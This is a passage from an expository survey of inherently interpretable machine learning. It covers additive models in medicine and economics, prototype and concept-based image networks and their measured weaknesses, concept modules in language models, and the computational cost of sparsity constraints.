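### The pneumonia study

In 2015, Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and his colleagues published *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the best-known medical study of these models. It revisited a 1990s project in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

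Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in that project. Another team trained a rule-learning program on the same records, and it learned the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, asthma would have made pneumonia more dangerous. Lipton adds that a hospital that used such a model for triage would treat these patients less aggressively, which would make the model's predictions false.

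The researchers knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected the networks for it. They worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed, and nobody could inspect the networks to find them. They therefore recommended logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate.

For the 2015 study, Caruana and his colleagues trained a GAM with selected two-feature terms on the records of 14,199 patients. The term for asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and this time the effect was visible in a plot. A history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because doctors treat such patients quickly.

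The study is good evidence that experts can recognise an absurd pattern in a model, and weaker evidence that they would recognise a subtle one. Any doctor knows that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia, but a sodium curve that treatment had flattened by a third might look normal. Rudin and colleagues list using GAMs to uncover missing causes and faulty records as an open challenge.

### Three ways to correct the asthma term

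Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 0.61. The hospital could edit the term, remove the feature and retrain, or retrain with a constraint that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk.

Editing means replacing −0.5 with another number, perhaps 0 or 0.4, and leaving every other curve alone. The user doesn't need to retrain the model or look at the patients' records again. Nori and colleagues note that users can therefore repair errors caused by the random noise added in training to protect privacy, without weakening that protection.

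Removing the asthma feature before training is less reliable, because the model may learn the same pattern from other features. If the records show who uses an inhaler, the retrained model will learn that inhalers lower the risk of death. It will still rate patients with asthma as low-risk, and the cause will be harder to see.

Constraining the asthma effect to be non-negative has the same result as removing the feature. When a yes-or-no feature has its own term and the loss is convex, as logistic loss is, the best constrained model sets an otherwise negative effect to exactly zero, so it again relies on the inhaler feature instead. Editing the model after training has a different result because the asthma term captured much of the pattern during training, so the other curves picked up less of it.

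Editing the asthma term has drawbacks. If inhaler use carries part of the effect, the edit corrects only the rest. The edited model will also look less accurate on the old records, where patients with asthma did survive more often. Finally, somebody has to choose the new value. Zero would wrongly imply that asthma makes no difference, and nobody can estimate a better value from the records because they contain few untreated patients with asthma.

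### Sub-models for credit and inflation

A GAM with dozens of curves can be easier to use if the curves belong to meaningful groups. In 2018 Chen, Rudin and others built a two-layer additive model for a competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. They divided 23 features of loan applicants into ten groups, such as those about late payments. Each group has its own small model, which adds step functions of its features and converts the total into a probability of default. A second layer combines the ten probabilities, each with its own weight, into a final risk. A loan officer can read the ten results first and then examine only the groups with a high probability of default. The researchers reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks on the competition data.

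Because each group's total is converted to a probability, the features are no longer strictly additive. If an applicant's late-payment total rises from 0 to 1, that group's probability rises from 50% to 73%, but a rise from 3 to 4 only moves it from 95% to 98%. An extra late payment therefore matters less for someone whose record is already poor, which may be realistic but does not show up in a single curve.

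Economists have extended the idea to blocks of features. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, defines a block-additive model as one that sorts the features into blocks, lets them interact freely within a block, and adds up the blocks' outputs. The paper describes a 2021 model of American bond returns by Bianchi and others, with blocks that included output, housing and the labour market. That model performed at least as well as an unrestricted neural network, which suggests that interactions between the blocks mattered little.

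*Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) applied the method to British consumer prices. The model divides more than 50 monthly indicators into a trend block, which includes inflation expectations, and four blocks for domestic demand, domestic supply, global demand and global supply. It starts from the 2% inflation target and adds one tree per block, in random order, in each of up to 200 rounds. Some indicators appear in two blocks with opposite monotonicity constraints. For example, low unemployment can only raise predicted inflation in the demand block and only lower it in the supply block.

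The table shows each model's forecast error divided by that of a simple model that uses only past inflation, so 0.90 means an error 10% smaller. Lasso is a linear model that sets some weights to zero.

| Forecast | Period | Block model | Ordinary boosting | Random forest | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inflation, 1 month ahead | 2000–2019 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
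| Monthly inflation, 6 months ahead | 2000–2019 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Monthly inflation, 12 months ahead | 2000–2019 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Yearly inflation, 12 months ahead | 2000–2019 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Ordinary boosting and the random forest, both black boxes, were more accurate than the block model in every comparison before 2020 and less accurate in every comparison afterwards. Over the whole period, the block model was as accurate or slightly more accurate. Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the structure did not reduce accuracy. That is fair for the full sample, but the result depends on five years dominated by a single surge in prices, and in calmer years the structure reduced accuracy modestly.

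The blocks are also less transparent than the groups in the credit model. People can read the sum of the blocks directly, but the trees inside a block can combine many indicators. Buckmann and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to show what each indicator contributes.

### Correlated features

If two kidney tests almost always agree, a model can give them weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 with nearly the same accuracy. With 5 and −3, a bad result on the second test appears to protect the patient. Because all these models fit the data about equally well, the individual curves may mean little.

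One answer is to fix a convention for dividing the shares. An EBM trains on features in rotation, which gives correlated features similar shares and at least avoids the 5 and −3. But the equal shares come from the training schedule and don't show that both tests matter. Buckmann and Potjagailo note that high correlations in economic data make it hard to find a stable sparse model, and they suggest grouping related indicators into blocks instead. Users can then interpret a block's total and ignore how the indicators divide it.

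The inflation study shows that the same problem can also occur between blocks. When Buckmann and colleagues trained the trend block first, its contribution grew substantially and those of demand and supply shrank. Training the global blocks first increased the global contributions instead. The predicted inflation rate stayed broadly the same.

The opposite constraints on unemployment do not uniquely determine how the model divides inflation between demand and supply. If low unemployment adds another 0.3 points to inflation through the demand block and subtracts another 0.3 through the supply block, the prediction does not change and both blocks still obey their constraints. The timing of the rises and falls held under every training order, as did the finding that supply dominated the recent surge. A central bank can therefore trust those results more than the exact number of percentage points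 the model assigns to demand.

### Many plots

A person can understand each of 46 curves without understanding the model. To see why two patients have different risks, they may have to compare 46 pairs of values, plus any two-feature terms. Barbiero and colleagues similarly argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that nobody can reason with a rule that has a thousand conditions, even if each condition is clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, also from 2026, places EBMs under decomposability and sparse trees under simulatability, Lipton's test for whole models.

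Defenders of GAMs can reply that most uses do not require reading the entire model. The contributions to a prediction are exact, so a doctor can sort them and read the five largest. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats older patients needs only the age curve, if age appears in no two-feature term.

Evidence from users supports part of this reply. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which data scientists used additive models more accurately than Shapley values and with less mental effort. The study compared two kinds of tool, so it doesn't show how many curves people can manage. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure decomposability. In its survey, people predicted how a formula would behave as one variable moved through a range, and their answers were marked right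 or wrong. A similar test with 5, 15 and 46 curves would address the objection directly. Until then, a penalty on the number of curves is a sensible precaution, and FastSparse can reduce that number by leaving features out.

### Different algorithms, different stories

Chang, Caruana and others compared many ways of training GAMs in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (2021). They found that equally accurate GAMs could show different and even contradictory patterns in the same data, partly because of the training methods. Smooth curves turn a jump at age 65 into a gentle slope, trees keep the jump, and a very sparse model may drop age altogether if another feature is a good substitute. They warned that sparse GAMs can miss patterns that affect small groups of patients. They considered tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall, though several of the researchers had helped develop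 those models.

Some of the disagreement comes from chance, and statisticians can estimate how much. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the training to make each curve's uncertainty easier to analyse. Its algorithm fits each tree to a random sample of the cases, moves the tree's average into the model's constant term, and averages the trees for a feature instead of adding them up. Averaging makes each curve settle at half the true effect. If the true effect is 2 and the curve has reached 1, the next tree predicts the remaining 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The algorithm therefore doubles the curves at the end.

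A range of uncertainty around a curve can show whether a bump at age 65 would probably reappear with new patients and the same algorithm. It does not account for the choice of algorithm, since a smoothing method could remove the bump from every sample. Before treating the bump as a fact about patients, a developer should also train a smooth GAM and a sparse one, and check the records of patients on either side of 65.

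## Prototypes and separated concepts in neural networks

An additive model's curve for age is readable because age means the same thing in every patient's record. But a pixel may show a bird's eye in one photograph and a leaf in the next, so giving each pixel its own curve or limiting the number of pixels does not make an image model readable.

Researchers therefore restrict a later stage of the calculation. A neural network turns an image, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, called its latent representation, and predicts from the last list. Some designers make the prediction depend on comparisons with stored pieces of training images. Others give names such as "bone spur" or "black wing" to particular numbers in the representation. Sparsity also helps here, because ten comparisons are easier to follow than 2,000. But the layers that process the pixels remain unreadable, so these networks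 are only partially interpretable.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) in *This Looks Like That* and trained it to recognise 200 bird species. An ordinary image network first reduces a 224-by-224-pixel photograph to a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers that describes roughly one patch of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length, and ProtoPNet stores ten for each species, or 2,000 in all.

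To compare a patch $z$ with a prototype $p$, the network adds up the squared differences between the two lists, which gives the squared distance $\lVert z-p\rVert^2$, and converts this into a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The score falls towards zero as the distance grows, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite when the lists are identical. For each prototype, the network scores all 49 patches and keeps the highest score, so a head prototype can match a head anywhere in the picture. It then multiplies each prototype's score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and converts the totals into probabilities.

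The table works through one prediction with invented numbers, using three prototypes, two species and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001.

| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest patch | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.02 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Woodpecker's wing | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Sparrow's head | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The woodpecker's total is 7.1 and the sparrow's is 1.2, which gives the woodpecker a probability of 99.7%. A birdwatcher who thinks the wing match is wrong can subtract 2.4 and see that the head alone would still give 97%. The model computes its prediction from these comparisons, so they are not a post-hoc explanation.

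### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages. The first fits the image layers and the prototypes together by minimizing

$$\text{average prediction loss}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}.$$

The clustering term, Clst, is the average squared distance from each training image's closest patch to the nearest prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, is minus the corresponding average for prototypes of other species. If the smallest squared distance from a woodpecker photograph's patches is 0.1 to a woodpecker prototype and 0.6 to any other species' prototype, the photograph contributes 0.1 to Clst and −0.6 to Sep, before averaging. Both terms are soft constraints, with Clst pulling patches towards prototypes of their own species and Sep pushing them away from the others. During this stage, each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5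 for every other.

The second stage, projection, imposes a hard constraint by replacing each prototype with the network's representation of the nearest patch from any training photograph of its species. This ensures that each prototype, a list of numbers that might otherwise correspond to no picture, represents a real patch that software can display. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, the network's confident correct predictions do not change.

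The last stage adjusts only the final weights and penalizes those that connect a prototype to other species. This pushes most of them from −0.5 towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

ProtoPNet needs only a species name for each training photograph, not labels for parts such as heads or wings. For the main tests, however, the researchers cropped the photographs using boxes that people had drawn around the birds. The table compares test accuracy on the cropped photographs for the same image networks with and without prototypes, averaged over three runs.

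| Image network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes increased accuracy for both VGG networks and reduced it by at most 3.5 percentage points for the other networks. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model used 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best network in the comparison reached 86.5%. Researchers have since adapted the design to other data, including mammograms and EEG recordings.

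### Patches that look alike only to the network

ProtoPNet shows which two patches it matched, but not what made their lists of numbers similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether its matches agree with human judgement. They began with correctly classified photographs in which, for example, a head prototype matched the bird's head. To move the match elsewhere, they altered some of the colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. The head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, often with a very high score, while the predicted species stayed correct. In samples of 200 photographs, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

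The second experiment is more worrying because it used an ordinary defect, whereas the first required deliberately crafted noise. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which look almost the same as the originals. Three ProtoPNets classified 80–82% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45–50% when none were. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression, although their prototypes were shown as pictures of birds. The same could happen with medical images if one hospital treats most of the severe cases and has a different scanner from the others.

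Both problems have partial remedies. Training on altered images reduced the first attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, raised accuracy on uncompressed photographs to 76–78%. This has little downside, but a developer would first have to suspect that compression was the problem.

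*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses a second method to explain what ProtoPNet's prototypes represent. This can make a match easier to interpret, but it relies on a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was meant to make unnecessary.

### The HIVE user study

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use prototypes to judge a network's predictions. It recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each of 19 studies. The studies covered ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and two methods that highlight parts of the image.

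In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree they accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, with the names hidden, and had to choose the right one. When the network's own prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces heatmaps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time. When the network was wrong, their success rate with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, and Kim and colleagues give no corresponding figures for the prototype models.

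Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the relationship was not statistically significant, but the reported p-values correspond to a sample of only about ten data points. The test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so the evidence of a mismatch between human ratings and model scores is stronger for ProtoTree.

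*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, grouping the prototypes by species, and hiding the similarity scores. Without the scores, participants cannot retrace the calculation in the table above. The criticism is fair, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies struggled with the full versions. ProtoTree's 511 decision points, for example, overwhelmed them. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that HIVE's participants lacked expertise in birds, which is a limitation. A radiologist looking at scans might notice a bad match that a layperson would miss.

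Despite their mistakes, participants valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk settings and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Letting users reject prototypes

Even a user who notices a bad prototype can't simply delete it, because training set the other weights on the assumption that it would be there. Retraining can take days and may not solve the problem. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead prepare a large set of almost equally good networks in advance and let the user choose among them. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the image layers and prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights, $w$. With everything else fixed, the training loss $L$ has a single lowest value, at $w^*$, and close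 to that point

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around $w^*$. Proto-RSet lets each prototype count only towards its own species. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, this shrinks $H$ from 160 billion entries to four million.

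Rejecting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the choice of weights to a flat slice of the ellipsoid. Every set of weights in the slice works without the prototype and keeps the loss below the limit. Suppose two prototypes match nearly the same photographs, and changing their weights by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by $0.1(a^2+1.8ab+b^2)$. If the first has a weight of 1, deleting it and changing nothing else raises the loss by 0.1. If the second weight also rises by 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.019. A limit of 0.05 above the minimum therefore allows the deletion only if the second weight is adjusted too. If no set of weights in the ellipsoid gives the prototype a weight of zero, the software warns the user that the prototype is essential.

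In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, so the network learned prototypes of squares. They asked 31 laypeople to remove these prototypes using Proto-RSet. Participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes, including two minutes of computing. Removing the same prototypes with ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, took 94 minutes of computing. Proto-RSet reduced accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on average. ProtoPDebug raised it by 0.8, but its results varied much more and were sometimes far worse.

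They also used Proto-RSet to simplify a network that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either duplicated others or matched areas outside the lesion. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned against removing the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Donnelly and colleagues present this warning as protection against an unreasonable request. But the tenth prototype also seemed to match something irrelevant, so the warning may equally mean that the network depends on an artefact in the images. If the test images share the artefact, we can't tell from the fall in accuracy which explanation is right.

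Proto-RSet deals well with visibly bad prototypes, such as coloured squares. It doesn't solve the problem of hidden compression traces, because it leaves the image layers unchanged. A user has no reason to reject a prototype that looks like a bird's head, even if it also responds to compression traces.

### Concept whitening

Prototypes have no names, and two people may describe the same one differently. Concept whitening starts from names instead. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, modify one layer of a network so that each concept of interest has its own direction in the latent representation. (The first author is Zhi Chen, while ProtoPNet's is Chaofan Chen.)

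In an ordinary network, comparing directions can make different concepts look similar. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, which average (10, 1) for aeroplanes and (10, −1) for beds. The directions from the origin to these two points are only 11 degrees apart, so a method that compares directions would treat aeroplanes and beds as almost the same concept. Subtracting the overall average removes the shared 10 and leaves the two pointing in opposite directions.

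Whitening performs this subtraction, then rescales and mixes the numbers so that all have the same spread and no two are correlated. The numbers stay uncorrelated however the axes are rotated, so concept whitening can choose the rotation. Given example images for each concept, it searches for the rotation that gives the aeroplane images the highest average value on the first axis, the bed images on the second, and so on. The network repeats this search during training.

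The method needs labelled examples of each concept, but these can come from a separate collection, so the images for the main task don't need concept labels. The researchers report that a pretrained network with one modified layer matched the original's accuracy on large datasets after at most one more pass through the training data.

The new axes show what a layer has learned about a concept, which may be less than the concept's name suggests. In early layers, the aeroplane axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the bed axis responded to warm colours. Because the axes must be uncorrelated, those for beds and pillows, which often appear together, cannot both match the true labels exactly. Later layers can also combine the axes in any way, so the method doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a full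 explanation would require more constraints and reduce flexibility.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and then predicts the answer from those alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays and another that identifies birds. In the first, a network scores ten features, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and a smaller network turns the scores into a grade. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and the smaller network updates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels and found that they improved accuracy substantially.

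The method needs concept labels for the training images, which take much more work than collecting examples for concept whitening. Radiologists had assessed all ten features for the X-ray data. The bird data came with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, but these labels were noisy, so the researchers gave each attribute the value most common for the bird's species. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label, even in photographs where the wings were hidden. In such a photograph, the network can get the wing colour right only by recognising the species from other features, which reverses the intended order of reasoning.

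Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with a standard network. Independent training fits the second part to the true concept labels, while sequential training fits it to the first part's predictions. Joint training fits both parts together by minimizing

$$\text{loss on the answer}+\lambda\sum_j \text{loss on concept } j.$$

| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
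| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors use the same ten features to decide the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The bird models predicted the attributes well, with an error rate of about 3%.

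Later methods need fewer labels. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Yuksekgonul and others that uses a small set of images with concept labels to turn a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can be accurate and still carry other information. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings. A correct yes-or-no label for "black wings" can't tell them apart. But if the network gives every crow a score of 0.91 and every raven 0.97, both scores mean "yes", and the second part of the model can use the difference to separate the species perfectly. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training can encourage leakage, because a score that improves the final prediction lowers the total loss.

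*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ is the network's score for it, and $Y$ is the answer. The quantity $I$, mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true label provides no information about the species and the score provides one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

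*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. A model that passed on its concept scores as fractions still classified cases with high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, so the extra information could only have come from the fractions.

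Leakage also undermines corrections. If a birdwatcher raises a crow's "black wings" score from 0.91 to 1 because its wings are clearly black, the model may change its answer to raven. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training does not prevent this because it requires each score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. They add a penalty on any information in a score beyond what its concept requires.

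Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy on both concepts and answers but leak different amounts, and proposes scores to measure the difference. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), task leakage was 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, 0.1084 for a design called ProbCBM and 0.0017 for another called ECBM. ECBM's low score is hard to compare with the others because ECBM predicts the answer directly from the image, so its accuracy doesn't depend on leakage through the concepts. The comparison also used only one training run per design.

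Rounding every score to yes or no prevents a single score from carrying extra information in its decimals, but it can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If no listed concept separates crows from ravens, a bottleneck without leakage can't tell them apart. An expert who sees these errors can add the missing concept, whereas leakage would let the model succeed without anyone noticing that the list was incomplete.

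### Concepts inside language models

No short list of concepts covers every subject a language model must handle. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes designs that add an unnamed channel beside the named concepts, with training that tries to keep information about those concepts out of the channel. Codebook Features, another method in the survey, needs no concept labels. It restricts the model's internal states to a fixed set of codes, which often have recognisable meanings. Other researchers instead restrict the model's connections by training transformers in which most weights are zero.

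*Concept Layers* (2025) modifies an existing language model by projecting its internal states at any layer onto named concepts. The method adds no learned parameters and needs no text labeled with concepts. The paper reports that the modified model performs about as well as the original and that their outputs largely match.

The company Guide Labs instead trained its language model Steerling-8B with concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) collected descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

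An ordinary language model ends with a list of numbers, $h$, and scores each possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ with a list of weights, $W_y$. Steerling inserts a concept module just before this step. In simplified form, the module writes $h$ as a sum, so the score is also a sum:

$$h=\sum_k a_kv_k+u+r,\qquad \mathrm{score}(y)=\sum_k a_k\,(v_k\cdot W_y)+u\cdot W_y+r\cdot W_y$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, $a_k$ is its strength, $u$ is the contribution of unnamed concepts, and $r$ is the remainder. In an invented example, the token "insulin" might get 3.1 points from the concept "diabetes treatment", 0.6 from "medical writing", 1.8 from unnamed concepts and 0.2 from the remainder. These add up to exactly 5.7 points, but 2.0 of them don't come from any named concept. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing $a_k$, without retraining.

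Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with and without the concept module, varying the computation about a thousandfold. They report that the module made the models slightly worse, and that this gap did not grow with size. Larger models predicted the concepts better, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly, and relied less on the remainder. Their concept directions also matched the concepts' labels more closely. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2–16 times as much computation.

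These are the developer's own measurements, and they don't test whether people can use the concepts to find mistakes. A program produced most of the labels, so a concept called "legal advice" means whatever that program marked as legal advice. The transformer layers before the concept module remain unreadable, so the module may show that "diabetes treatment" raised the score for "insulin" without showing how the model classified the text as being about diabetes.

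Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a single concept layer shows only one stage of the calculation, so an auditor cannot trace a bad output to the step that caused it. He proposes several readable checkpoints rather than a fully readable network, which he thinks would reduce capacity too much. A layer with 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and language models appear to use these to store more concepts than they have numbers. Putting every concept at exact right angles to the others would limit the layer to 1,000 concepts. Yang's checkpoints remain a proposal for large language models, since existing systems of this kind mostly handle one narrow task and nobody has yet built a set of symbols broad enough for general use.

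## What the constraints cost in computation, data and expert work

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss, which calculus gives when the loss is smooth. The gradient shows, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The computer changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. This works even with billions of weights, because computing the gradient takes only a few times as long as computing the loss.

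The number of nonzero weights stays the same when a weight shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and drops only when the weight reaches exactly zero. The gradient of this count therefore doesn't show which features to drop. The algorithm has to compare whole sets of features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five features from 100 and 2.5 billion to choose five from 200.

### Hard in the worst case

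Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Suppose a dataset contains one healthy patient with no symptoms and many sick patients with several symptoms each. A decision tree checks one symptom at a time, and the healthy patient follows the "no" branch every time. A sick patient ends up in the same leaf unless that path includes a check for a symptom she has. To classify everyone correctly, the path must therefore check at least one symptom of every sick patient. The tree with the fewest leaves does this with the fewest symptoms.

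Finding that smallest group of symptoms is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, similar algorithms would exist for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Finding a sparse scoring system for the same patients is also hard, because every sick patient needs at least one symptom with positive points.

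A hardness proof has to cover the most difficult possible datasets, and real ones are often easier. If all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones have a fever, one question is enough and the search ends immediately. Real data often have a few strong features, which give the algorithm a good model early on, and it can then use that model's score to rule out most of the alternatives. Rudin reports that CORELS took less than a minute to find the best rule list for a set of criminal records from Florida and prove it optimal. RiskSLIM, by contrast, ran out of time on four of its six datasets. A developer can't predict from the theory whether a search will finish in time, so she has to run it and see how far from optimal the best model found might be.

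Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, even with just three on-off units. Developers don't attempt it, and stop training when the loss is low enough. Someone who wants a sparse tree or score can similarly settle for a good solution by using SPLIT or FasterRisk, which give up the proof of optimality for speed. Much of the computation in an exact search goes toward proving that the solution is optimal, which neural network training never does.

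Some constraints add almost no computation. If a logistic regression's weights must be positive or zero, its loss is still smooth and convex, and the algorithm only has to keep each weight from going below zero. Post-hoc explanations often take little computation too, since, as Rudin notes, most of them rely on derivatives.

### Training costs and running costs

A developer pays to train a model once, but each prediction adds a further cost. The intensive-care scores took up to two hours to train on a laptop, and a nurse can calculate them by hand. If a search costs $500 in computing time and hospitals use the resulting score for 100,000 patients, the search costs half a cent per patient.

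The parts added to make a neural network interpretable run with every prediction, but the extra computation can be modest. In Steerling-8B, the concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect its share to fall below 1% in the largest models. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version that represents each image with a list of numbers 72 times as long as the original, most of them zero. This added 14% to the parameters of the part that processes images. Memory was a tighter limit, because the lists could not grow further on graphics processors with 80 gigabytes.

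### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparsity inside a language model has required far more computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each internal unit is connected to many others. A unit also often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers expected units with few connections to be easier to understand.

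The researchers trained their models to predict Python code. After each ordinary training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with no limit on nonzero weights and gradually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This is a hard constraint, though the procedure doesn't prove that it has kept the best weights. On a small test problem, the researchers also tried a soft constraint, a smooth approximation to a penalty on nonzero weights. It gave a slightly higher loss than the hard constraint at every level of sparsity.

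To measure interpretability, the researchers looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks that each involve a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm gave every unit an on-off switch. Switching a unit off fixed it at its average value over the training data, regardless of the input. The algorithm looked for settings that kept both the task's loss and the number of active units low. Since an on-off switch has no slope, the algorithm replaced it with a smooth curve when computing gradients.

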